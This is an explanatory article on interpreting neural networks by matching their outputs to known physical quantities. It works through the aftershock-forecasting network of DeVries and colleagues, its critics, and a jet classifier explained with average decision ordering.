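# Explaining a neural network by matching its outputs to known physical quantities, and what that shows about its internal representations

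## Networks, hidden layers and physical quantities

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a body of data. Scientists train networks to forecast the weather, sort particle collisions and predict how molecules will behave. The results are often very accurate, but it is hard to learn anything from the networks themselves, because training produces thousands to billions of numbers with no indication of what each one represents.

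One common way to interpret a neural network is to look for a familiar physical quantity that rises and falls with its outputs. For example, in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) compared an aftershock network's forecasts with 40 stress metrics and found that three of the metrics each explained more than 98% of the variation in the forecasts.

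To judge whether a result like that is a discovery about what the network does internally, it helps to know what happens between a network's input and its output. A very small network is enough to show this.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

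Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The first hidden unit computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second has the same weights but a bias of −1, so it computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output unit computes y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂).

For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit gives 2, the second gives 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. For (0, 1), the hidden units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Across all four possible input pairs, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", and the example needs a hidden layer because a single unit cannot compute it.

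The numbers h₁ and h₂ are the network's hidden activations. "Hidden" means only that they lie between the input and the output, and anyone who has the weights can print their values.

Somebody picked these weights by hand. In a real network, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the outputs and the data, and nobody decides what any particular hidden unit should stand for. That matters because a network can usually get the right answers in more than one way. For example, another network for the same job has hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and an output unit that adds them.

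| Input | Hidden activations, sum network | Hidden activations, difference network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two networks compute the same function on these four inputs but take different steps to do it. In the sum network, h₁ is the number of ones in the input. The difference network's hidden layer does not encode this number, because its hidden units have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is therefore impossible to tell from the inputs and outputs in the table alone which network produced them.

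(Other inputs would give it away. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Any statement that two things agree with each other is a statement about some set of inputs, and it is worth asking which set.)

Trained networks also differ in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on a longer version of the same task, in which the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activations of small groups of hidden units from a run on one input into a run on another, looking for the smallest group that made the second run's output match the first's more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

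### The method in three steps

A candidate quantity is a known physical quantity, computed without the network, that someone proposes as an explanation of the network's outputs. For example, if a network predicts a car's braking distance from the car's speed and weight and the state of the road, one candidate quantity is the car's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed.

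The method goes like this:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs and record its outputs.
2. Compute each candidate quantity for the same inputs, using the standard formulas.
3. Measure how closely each candidate quantity tracks the outputs, and see which ones do so best.

Close statistical agreement at the last step counts as a match. The procedure doesn't require examining the network's internals, so it would work just as well on a remote network that returned only its outputs.

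The procedure also depends on the list of candidate quantities. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes verifying a concept from discovering one. It is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept that a researcher already has in mind, but usually very hard to find a new concept with no initial idea of what it might be. The three steps are a way of verifying, so the best match may surprise researchers, but it will always be a quantity that someone thought to include.

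Researchers have also interpreted networks by correlating activations inside them with features of the input. *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research* (Shen, 2017) lists this method among the techniques then in use. In one brain-imaging project, researchers split the recorded signal into frequencies and checked which ones the network's units responded to.

### Measuring agreement

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). If a candidate quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, and the network outputs 1, 3, 2 and 4 for them, the correlation is 0.8.

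Correlation measures only linear relationships. In the small exclusive-or networks, the number of ones in the input completely determines the output, but its correlation with the output is zero because the output rises and then falls as the count goes from 0 to 2.

Variance explained, written R², is the share of the variation in the outputs that a fit on the candidate quantity accounts for. To get it, fit a line or curve that predicts the outputs from the candidate quantity, add up the squared errors of the fit, and divide by the sum of the squared distances of the outputs from their own average. That fraction is what the fit leaves unexplained, so

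R² = 1 − (squared errors of the fit) / (squared distances from the average).

For the four pairs of numbers above, the squared errors from the best straight line add up to 1.8 out of a total of 5, so R² is 1 − 1.8/5 = 0.64. For a straight-line fit with one candidate quantity, R² is the square of the correlation.

R² depends on the kind of fit, and can differ greatly from one kind to another. In *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether two sets of coordinates describe the same event in spacetime, as recorded by two observers in relative motion. The network reduces each set of coordinates (t, x, y, z) to a single number before comparing the two. A fit that used only the coordinates themselves explained almost none of the variation in that number, with an R² of 0.0005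 on test data. When the fit could also use squares and products of the coordinates, R² rose to 0.989. The fitted formula was roughly 88(−t² + x² + y² + z²) − 60, and the part in brackets is the spacetime interval, on which all such observers agree.

This example departs from the three-step method because Wetzel, Melko and colleagues fitted a hidden activation. They had built the network so that all information had to pass through that one number, and most networks have no such number.

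The remaining measure, AUC, applies to classifiers, which sort cases into positive and negative. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a spam filter gives two spam emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two legitimate emails 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four spam-legitimate pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC stands for "area under the curve". Google's teaching page *Classification* explains that the curve plots the share of positives the classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, over every possible cut-off between the two classes.

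AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. A physical quantity can have an AUC too, since one can rank cases by it and count how many pairs are in the right order.

R² and AUC often appear together. In this method, R² compares the network only with a candidate quantity, while AUC compares a set of scores with what actually happened.

### Other ways to explain a network

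In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) arrange methods for interpreting networks along a range from correlational to causal evidence. Input attribution looks for the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, such as the pixels that led a network to label a picture "boat". Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by its internal activations and computations, and Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it also tests cause and effect by changing something inside the network. Matching a candidate quantity to the outputs is at the correlational end, with the other methods that examine only a network's inputs and outputs.

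Matching a network's outputs to known physical quantities closely resembles a branch of mechanistic interpretability that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls concept-based interpretability. Both start from a list of concepts that the network might use. Concept-based researchers then search the network's components for something that corresponds to each concept, whereas the matching method examines only the outputs.

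### Four claims that are easy to run together

Kinetic energy might match the braking network's outputs very well. The natural conclusion, that the network has learned that kinetic energy determines braking distance, contains at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Kinetic energy matches the outputs. On some set of inputs, a fit on kinetic energy accounts for nearly all the variation in the predicted distances. The evidence is a high R² on those inputs.
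2. Kinetic energy is decodable from the hidden activations. A probe, meaning a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from hidden activations, can compute it from what is in the hidden layers. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on new inputs.
3. The network uses kinetic energy. If someone changes the activations that carry it, the predicted distance changes as a change in kinetic energy would lead one to expect. The evidence is an intervention: a deliberate change to hidden activations, made to see how the output responds.
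4. Kinetic energy governs the braking distance of real cars. Here the evidence has to come from cars. Load one until it weighs twice as much, drive it at the same speed, and see whether it needs twice as much road to stop.

The exclusive-or networks show what it means for a quantity to be decodable and to be used. In the sum network, the number of ones in the input can be read directly from the hidden layer, because h₁ is that number. The network also uses it. When the input is (0, 1), replacing the hidden activations (1, 0) with (2, 1), the pair for a count of two, changes the output from 1 to 0. In the difference network, no probe could recover the count from the hidden layer.

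People who say that a network "represents" a quantity may mean either that the quantity is decodable or that the network uses it. Philosophers add further conditions, such as that the representation could be wrong.

The claim about nature differs from the other three, which are about the network. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes current interpretation methods for conflating auditing a model with drawing conclusions about the phenomenon it models. Wetzel and colleagues similarly warn in their physics review that interpreting an algorithm does not necessarily bring any understanding of the phenomenon. The network's accuracy also matters here. If the braking network predicts poorly, a quantity that closely matches its predictions will also describe braking poorly.

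## The aftershock network and the stress quantities that match it

A large earthquake, or mainshock, sets off smaller ones nearby, called aftershocks, for months afterwards. Seismologists have long had good rules for the size of the largest aftershock (Båth's law) and how quickly aftershocks become less frequent (Omori's law). DeVries and colleagues used their network to forecast where aftershocks will happen, which is much harder.

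### Stress and the Coulomb rule

Stress is force per unit area. Six numbers describe the stress at a point inside rock. Three are normal stresses, which squeeze or stretch the rock along the x, y and z axes, and three are shear stresses, which push neighbouring layers sideways past each other. Each number has a sign, which for a normal stress distinguishes squeezing from stretching.

When a fault slips, all six numbers change in the surrounding rock. Elasticity theory gives the changes at any point if the slip on each part of the fault is known.

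The most common way to turn these changes into a forecast is the Coulomb failure stress change. Imagine a second fault near the first, with friction holding its two sides together. The mainshock can bring it closer to slipping by pushing harder in the direction in which the sides would slide, or by easing the pressure that clamps them together. The Coulomb change combines the two effects:

Coulomb change = change in shear stress along the fault − friction coefficient × change in clamping pressure.

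Aftershocks should be common where this number is positive and rare where it is negative. Seismologists call the negative regions stress shadows. The number depends on which way the second fault faces, which is usually unknown. DeVries and colleagues assumed that the second fault is parallel to the mainshock fault and has a friction coefficient of 0.4.

The forecasting skill of Coulomb-based models was already controversial, according to Cattania, Werner and colleagues (2018). They cite an earlier evaluation on the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, in which a group of Coulomb models was less informative than purely statistical ones.

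### The data and the network

DeVries and colleagues used 199 published reconstructions of fault slip in 118 mainshocks. They divided the rock around each fault into cubes 5 km on a side, out to 100 km horizontally and down to 50 km, and calculated the stress change at the centre of each cube. They labelled a cube 1 if an earthquake catalogue listed at least one aftershock in it between one second and one year after the mainshock, and 0 if not.

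About three quarters of the mainshocks, chosen at random, went into the training data. They had 131,804 aftershocks in total, which explains the paper's figure of "more than 131,000 mainshock–aftershock pairs." But the network classifies cubes, and the training data held about 4.7 million. Only 85,850 cubes, less than 2%, contained an aftershock, so the researchers left out many of the empty cubes during training.

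The network has 12 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units each, and one output between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that a cube contains an aftershock. The first hidden layer has 650 parameters (12 × 50 weights and 50 biases), each of the other five has 2,550, and the output unit has 51, for a total of 13,451.

The network's inputs are the absolute values of the six stress changes and the negatives of those values, so it receives 3 and −3 whether a stress change is 3 or −3. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, list all twelve inputs and say that there is no physical reason for the choice. The six negative inputs add no information, since a unit can get the same effect by changing its weights on the positive ones.

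The network also handles each cube separately. It receives no information about the cube's location, its distance from the fault or what is happening in neighboring cubes.

### How well it forecast aftershocks

On the mainshocks that DeVries and colleagues had kept out of training, the network's AUC was 0.849. The AUC of the Coulomb change was 0.583, not much better than chance. Because the signs in some reconstructions were ambiguous, the researchers calculated four versions of the Coulomb change and kept the best one for each reconstruction, which favored the Coulomb change in the comparison.

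The network's AUC varied a lot between earthquakes. For example, it was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan but 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. So few cubes contain an aftershock that even a ranking with a high AUC produces mostly false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, only 6% of the cubes that the network flagged contained an aftershock, compared with 3% for the Coulomb change at its own cut-off.

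For a simple simulated earthquake, the Coulomb stress change predicts few aftershocks right beside the fault, in the stress shadow, and more in lobes that stretch out from its ends. The network predicts more aftershocks within about 10 km of the fault in every direction, with no stress shadow.

### The three quantities

Of the 40 candidate quantities, three matched the network's forecast best.

Two of these are easiest to define with principal stresses. For any state of stress, some rotation of the x, y and z axes makes all the shear stresses zero. The three remaining normal stresses are the principal stresses, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, from largest to smallest. Here they describe the stress change caused by the mainshock.

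- **Maximum change in shear stress** is half the difference between the largest and smallest principal stresses, (σ₁ − σ₃)/2. It is the largest shear that the stress change produces on any plane through the point.
- **The von Mises yield criterion** combines all three differences: √(½[(σ₁ − σ₂)² + (σ₂ − σ₃)² + (σ₃ − σ₁)²]). Engineers use it to predict when a metal will start to deform permanently.
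- **The absolute sum** is what one gets by dropping the signs of the six stress changes and adding them up: |σxx| + |σyy| + |σzz| + |σxy| + |σxz| + |σyz|.

The absolute sum is an odd quantity because it depends on how one draws the axes. Suppose a stress change consists of a single shear stress of 1 between the x and y directions, so the absolute sum is 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same stress appears as two normal stresses, 1 and −1, and the absolute sum is 2. The von Mises value (1.73) and the maximum shear (1) are the same in both cases. DeVries and colleagues noted this dependence and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed the absolute sum as an explanation of aftershock locations before.

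They presented the matches as an answer to the common complaint that deep learning produces black boxes. The abstract of a 2018 talk on the study at Nanyang Technological University contrasts that complaint with the study's "physically interpretable" patterns. In terms of the braking example, the paper makes the claim about matching, and it suggests the claim about nature by saying the quantities "may control earthquake triggering". It reports no examination of the hidden layers, so it has no direct evidence about whether the quantities can be decoded from those layers or whether the network uses them.

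### Where the 98% comes from

A reader of the paper's abstract might assume that the figure of more than 98% refers to the network's predictions for the test earthquakes. It refers to simulated ones. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Simulate an earthquake on a straight fault 60 km long, whose two sides slide past each other horizontally by exactly 1 m everywhere.
2. Calculate the stress changes over a square 300 km on a side, centred on the fault, and run the network on them.
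3. Average the network's forecast over the different compass directions in which the fault could run.
4. Calculate each candidate quantity for the same square and average it in the same way. Then scale it, shift it and pass it through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Work out how much of the variance in the averaged forecast the result explains.

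The three quantities also passed 98% on a second simulated earthquake, in which one side of a sloping fault rides up over the other.

The sigmoid is a reasonable choice because the network's output runs from 0 to 1 while stress can take any value, so a straight-line fit would have understated how well the candidate quantities match the network. Simulated faults are a bigger limitation. Real faults bend and slip unevenly, and the stress around them is much less regular. The 98% figure does not measure how closely any of the quantities follows the network's forecasts for real earthquakes such as Kobe or Chi-Chi.

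The paper reports that maximum shear and von Mises, each used alone, forecast aftershocks of the test earthquakes with an AUC of about 0.847, almost the same as the network's 0.849. This is some evidence that the network's forecasts match those from the two quantities, but it is weaker than a high R² on the same earthquakes would be, because two forecasts can have the same AUC while disagreeing about which cubes are likely to have aftershocks.

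The network's inputs depend on the coordinate axes, as the absolute sum does, so the network may give different forecasts for two identical faults that point in different directions. Averaging over compass directions hides any such differences, along with much of what distinguishes the absolute sum from the other two quantities, which do not depend on direction. The matches could well be looser for a single fault in a single direction.

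A few other quantities on the list came close to these three, each explaining more than 90% of the variance on the first simulated fault. One of them was built only from the shear stresses on planes parallel to the fault. Many of these quantities are large near the fault and small far away, so they tend to match both the network and one another.

### What the inputs rule out

The network cannot compute two of the three quantities exactly. This follows by arithmetic from its list of inputs, without any experiment.

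Suppressing the signs of a stress change can make two different cases identical. For example, two stress changes with no shear components could have normal stresses of 1, 1 and 0 in the first case and 1, −1 and 0 in the second. Without the signs, the network receives the same twelve numbers for both and must give the same output. But the von Mises value is 1 in the first case and 1.73 in the second, and the maximum shear is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

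| Normal stresses (no shear) | Absolute values the network receives | Absolute sum | Von Mises | Maximum shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows show a more extreme case. Equal stress from all sides produces no shear, so both quantities are zero. Reversing one of the three stresses makes both quantities large but doesn't change the network's inputs.

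Both quantities depend on differences between normal stresses, which can't be determined from magnitudes alone. If two stresses each have magnitude 1, they differ by 0 when their signs match and by 2 when their signs are opposite. More layers or more training would not help, because the signs are missing from the network's input.

Two stress changes that give the same inputs also give the same values in all 300 hidden units, so we know without inspecting the hidden layers that no probe, however complicated, could tell them apart. The exact von Mises value and the exact maximum shear therefore can't be decoded from this network. An approximation might be decodable if certain combinations of signs are much more common around real faults. The network could then learn the typical value for each set of absolute values, which might be close to the exact value for most cubes.

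Of the three quantities that match the network about equally well, the absolute sum is the only one the network could compute exactly. It is the sum of six of the inputs, so a single unit could calculate it by giving each of them a weight of 1. It also has the least physical meaning of the three. The match does not show that the network computes the absolute sum, because countless other functions of the same six numbers would fit the forecasts about as well.

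### Two parameters instead of 13,451

The best-known criticism of the study was about the size of the network. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, first rebuilt the network and got the same AUC of 0.85. They then replaced it with a single sigmoid unit whose only input was the logarithm of one stress quantity. This is logistic regression with two parameters, a weight and a bias. With any of the three matching quantities as input, the AUC was again 0.85, and 5.4% of the alarms were correct, the same share as for the rebuilt network. *Nature*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

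The single unit has the same AUC as the stress quantity it takes as input. With a positive weight, the unit's output rises when the stress quantity rises, so both rank the cubes in the same order, and AUC depends only on that ranking. The two adjustable numbers turn stress into a probability but cannot change the AUC. In effect, Mignan and Broccardo had measured how well the stress quantities forecast aftershocks by themselves, and DeVries and colleagues had already published that figure for two of them.

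Meade (2019), the senior author of the original study, made a similar point in a published reply. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes Meade as calling a simpler model's close approximation "a core result of our paper". Mignan told Synced that Meade had dismissed Occam's razor in this answer, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that work equally well.

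Meade is right that the paper reported the approximation. But Mignan and Broccardo also objected that no network was needed to discover the stress quantities, and this is harder to answer. All four researchers behind the 2018 study had also worked on *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (Meade, DeVries and colleagues, 2017), which ranked 38 stress metrics by how well they accounted for aftershock locations. According to Mignan and Broccardo, that paper had already reported AUCs of about 0.85 for the same quantities. (The absolute sum may be an exception, because DeVries and colleagues describe it as new.) So the researchers already had good reason to expect that some of the quantities on their list of candidates would forecast aftershocks well. A network trained to forecast aftershocks was then likely to produce outputs that resembled those quantities.

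The original paper also contains evidence that the network's extra 13,449 parameters give it little or no advantage. When DeVries and colleagues left out the deepest cubes, where aftershocks are rare, the network's AUC was 0.833, slightly below the 0.838 of both maximum shear and von Mises. However, they also trained 20 more networks on data with only one reconstruction per mainshock, and 18 of those did better than the two quantities.

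#### Distance and slip

Mignan and Broccardo also tried a model with no stress in it at all. Its inputs are a cube's distance from the part of the fault that broke and the average distance that the fault slipped, both in metres. The model calculates

10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 log₁₀(slip)

and passes the result through a sigmoid. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly above the network's.

For a mainshock with 1 m of slip, the formula gives 0.71 at 10 km from the fault, 0.5 at about 24 km and 0.19 at 100 km. The training data had equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, so these values are not real-world probabilities. The weight on distance is twice the weight on slip, so the model reaches 0.5 at twice the distance when there is four times as much slip.

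Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains why such a simple model might do so well. Statistical seismologists already knew that aftershocks become steadily less frequent with distance from the fault. The absolute sum and the von Mises value are never negative and also decrease with distance, so they could work mainly as stand-ins for distance. If so, their success would not show that shear stress in particular triggers aftershocks.

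These results also don't show that the network uses distance. Distance to the fault was one of the 40 candidates, and it matched the network less closely than the top three did. The result for distance and slip concerns how well one can forecast aftershocks, and it gives no information about how the network forecasts them.

#### The data leakage complaint

Data scientist Rajiv Shah also criticized the paper, in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), but for a different reason. Shah had found that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data, the reverse of what normally happens. Shah took this as a sign of data leakage, in which information about the test cases slips into training and inflates the score. Shah sent the analysis to *Nature*, which declined to correct the paper, saying its authors were mainly interested in insight into the natural world and less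 in the design of the algorithm. DeVries and Meade wrote in their own response that insight had been their goal and that they had achieved it.

A test score can be high by chance rather than because of a mistake in the method. Some earthquakes are much easier to forecast than others, as Kobe and Chi-Chi show, so a random quarter of the mainshocks could include more than its share of easy ones. DeVries and colleagues also kept all the reconstructions of any one mainshock together, in either the training set or the test set.

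Leakage would not weaken the physical claim much. Maximum shear and von Mises stress are formulas with no trained parameters, so leaked information could not have raised their AUC of 0.847. It could have raised the network's score and affected what the network learned, so leakage is a more serious concern for interpreting the network than for studying earthquakes.

### Testing the stress quantities on real aftershocks

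Seismologists have also tested the claim about nature.

The most favourable evidence comes from Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* They set out to challenge the finding that simpler quantities beat the Coulomb change. Using 289 reconstructions of fault slip, they tried to give the Coulomb change a better chance by allowing for rock layers and for nearby faults that face in different directions. They also tested how well each method estimated the number of aftershocks, as well as whether a cube had any. The simple stress metrics still did better than the classic Coulomb calculation.

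Those metrics also did better than Mignan and Broccardo's model of distance and slip, which counts against the idea that the stress quantities are only stand-ins for distance. In *Improving empirical aftershock modeling*, Bach and Hainzl (2012) compared several kinds of forecast on three Californian earthquakes and found that the shape and position of the fault were the most valuable information. Maps of stress change further improved the forecasts of aftershocks away from the fault.

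The main argument against the stress quantities is that they all describe only the change in stress that the mainshock caused, whereas an earthquake depends on the total stress in the rock. Terakawa, Matsu'ura and Noda make this argument in *Elastic strain energy and pore-fluid pressure control of aftershocks*.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the rock already carries a shear stress of 10 and the mainshock changes it by 3. The rock is closer to breaking if the stress rises to 13, and further from breaking if it falls to 7. The energy stored by shear is proportional to the square of the stress, so it rises from 100 to 169 in the first case and falls to 49 in the second. The maximum change in shear stress is 3 in both cases. It can never be negative, so using it to predict aftershocks means counting every change as a push towards another earthquake. Terakawa and colleagues point out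 that this would make sense only if the rock had carried no shear stress to begin with, and then there would have been no energy for the mainshock to release.

They also object to the absolute sum because its value depends on the choice of axes. Whether rock breaks cannot depend on that choice, so the sum is a poor candidate for a cause.

Terakawa and colleagues proposed a metric that accounts for the stress already in the rock and for changes in the pressure of fluid in the rock's pores, which can push a fault open and let it slip. They tested it on 12,175 aftershocks of the Landers earthquake. The table gives the AUC of each quantity. It also gives the share of cubes each quantity flagged among those with aftershocks (hits) and among those without (false alarms), at the cut-off that maximizes the gap between the two shares.

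| Quantity | AUC | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb change | 0.667 | 48% | 9% |
| Absolute sum | 0.673 | 63% | 37% |
| Maximum shear | 0.686 | 71% | 41% |
| Terakawa and colleagues' metric | 0.759 | 63% | 16% |

For this earthquake, maximum shear gets a slightly higher AUC than the Coulomb change by raising far more false alarms. The gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate is 30 percentage points for maximum shear and 40 for the Coulomb change, so which quantity looks better depends on the measure.

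The new metric's advantage comes entirely from the changes in fluid pressure. Without them, its AUC was 0.682, slightly below that of maximum shear. To estimate those changes, Terakawa and colleagues used earthquakes from the year after the mainshock, the same year as the aftershocks that the metric was supposed to account for. The metric may therefore be a good way to explain aftershocks after the fact, but it does not forecast them. The result also comes from only one earthquake, Landers. Their physical objection doesn't depend on these numbers, though, and seems stronger than the numerical evidence.

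They also suggest why maximum shear might do well for the wrong reason. It is always highest close to the fault, where many aftershocks happen. Some of those aftershocks may have another cause, such as rising fluid pressure, but a quantity that picks out the area around the fault would match their locations anyway.

Mignan suggests that the Coulomb change may not have been tested fairly. Assuming the mainshock released all the stress that had built up in the region, the Coulomb change becomes positive all around the fault, much like the network's forecast. Mignan guesses that the Coulomb change would then have an AUC of about 0.85, but calls this speculation.

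Seismologists still use the Coulomb stress change. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes aftershocks as concentrating where the mainshock raised Coulomb stress. It adds that others occur even in the stress shadows, where passing seismic waves can set them off, an effect called dynamic triggering.

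## How closely a quantity matches the outputs, and why several can match at once

Three stress quantities each showed more than 98% agreement with the aftershock network's outputs, including one whose value depends on the choice of axes. Ties like this are common, partly because of how researchers measure agreement and partly because of the inputs on which they measure it.

### Rank correlation and mutual information

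Unlike R², which depends on the sizes of the numbers, rank correlation depends only on their order. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of input pairs that the candidate quantity and the output put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For the candidate values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the outputs 1, 3, 2 and 4, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so Kendall's correlation is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

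Rank correlation is useful when the output rises steadily with the candidate quantity but not in a straight line, because it doesn't require guessing the shape of the curve. But it can miss very large errors. Suppose a formula gives braking distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres for four cars, and a network predicts 10, 20, 30 and 400. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, while a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.64.

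Rank correlation also misses relationships that rise and then fall. Mutual information catches these. It measures how much one value reduces the uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, use a version scaled to run from 0 to 1:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / √(H(X) H(Y))

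Here p(x, y) is the probability of getting the values x and y together, and H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the uncertainty about X. The result is 0 if the two quantities are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

In the exclusive-or networks, the output is 0 for half of the inputs, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The uncertainty about the number of ones in the input is 1.5 bits. This number determines the output, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information, which scales to 1/√1.5, or about 0.82, even though their correlation is zero. The scaled value is less than 1 because an output of 0 could come from no ones or from two.

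High mutual information between a quantity and a network's outputs doesn't mean that the quantity could replace the network. For example, the number of ones in two input bits fully determines their exclusive-or, but no single cut-off on that number reproduces it, because any cut-off that puts one above the line also puts two above it. For quantities that vary continuously, researchers usually have to sort the values into bins before calculating mutual information, and the result depends on the bins.

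Roxlo and Reece compared hidden units with variables designed by physicists. Their networks learned to distinguish collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary collisions. Some hidden units had high mutual information with the well-known variable m_T2. But on closer inspection, the network seemed to follow a simpler pattern than m_T2. It favoured collisions in which the missing momentum pointed away from both of the detected electrons or muons.

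### Decision ordering

*Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) compares classifiers using average decision ordering (ADO). Like AUC, ADO is based on pairs of one positive (signal) case and one negative case. It is the probability that two classifiers put a randomly chosen pair in the same order, whether or not that order is right.

The earlier spam filter example shows why this is worth measuring separately. The filter gave two spam emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two legitimate emails 0.6 and 0.1, for an AUC of 0.75. A second filter that swaps the scores of the two spam emails also has an AUC of 0.75. But the two filters order only two of the four spam-legitimate pairs the same way, so the ADO is 0.5, the value expected from two unrelated rankings.

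An ADO of 0 means that one classifier reverses every decision of the other. Flipping one classifier's scores would undo this reversal, so Faucett and colleagues treat 0 as equivalent to 1 and report values between 0.5 and 1.

Any two accurate classifiers agree on most signal-background pairs, so a high ADO alone doesn't show that they work the same way. If two classifiers each have an AUC of 0.95, each orders 5% of the pairs incorrectly. They can disagree on at most 10% of pairs, so their ADO is at least 0.90. ADO also doesn't measure how a classifier orders two signals or two backgrounds.

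### Rebuilding a jet classifier from known quantities

Faucett and colleagues used ADO to translate a network into quantities that physicists understand. The network's task is to distinguish between two kinds of jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced when protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider. One kind comes from a fast-moving W boson, a heavy particle that can decay into two quarks and leave a jet with two clusters of energy. An ordinary jet comes from a single quark or gluon and usually has one cluster.

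The network to be explained was a convolutional network that received each jet as an image of 32 × 32 cells, showing how much momentum landed in each cell. The data were 5 million simulated collisions, half signal and half background. The network reached an AUC of 0.9531, compared with 0.9504 for a small network that received only six standard jet quantities, such as the jet's mass. The gap is tiny, but it was about nine times its margin of error, so the large network must have used information that the small one did not.

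The researchers used energy flow polynomials as candidate quantities. These are sums over groups of cells. Each term multiplies the cells' shares of the jet's momentum, raised to a power κ, by the angles between the cells, raised to a power β. A high κ gives more weight to energetic particles, and a low β gives more weight to small angles. With κ = 0 and one cell per group, the sum counts the cells that recorded something, which is roughly the number of particles. Varying the groups and powers gave 7,545 candidates.

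The search goes like this:

1. Train a small network on the known quantities chosen so far.
2. Find the signal-background pairs that the small network and the large one put in different orders.
3. On those pairs alone, calculate the ADO between the large network and each candidate.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ADO, retrain the small network, and repeat until the two networks agree closely enough.

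#### One quantity closes the gap

Starting from the six standard quantities, one addition was enough. The winner was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad),

where each z is a cell's share of the momentum, each θ is the angle between two cells, and the sum runs over all groups of four cells. Adding it raised the small network's AUC to 0.9528, level with the large network within the margin of error. Physicists had not used this kind of quantity for W jets before.

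However, the ADO between the small and large networks was 0.971 before the addition and 0.971 after it. The two networks were now equally accurate but still disagreed on about 3% of pairs. (If they made their mistakes on unrelated pairs, the ADO would be about 0.91, so that is a better baseline here than 0.5.)

The top candidate was also only slightly ahead of the others. On the pairs in dispute, its ADO with the large network was 0.6207, while the second and third candidates both had 0.6205 and the tenth had 0.6180. Faucett and colleagues caution that these differences are too small for the exact ranking to mean much. The third candidate was the number of particles, which has little in common with the formula above. Adding it instead of the top candidate gave an AUC of 0.9525.

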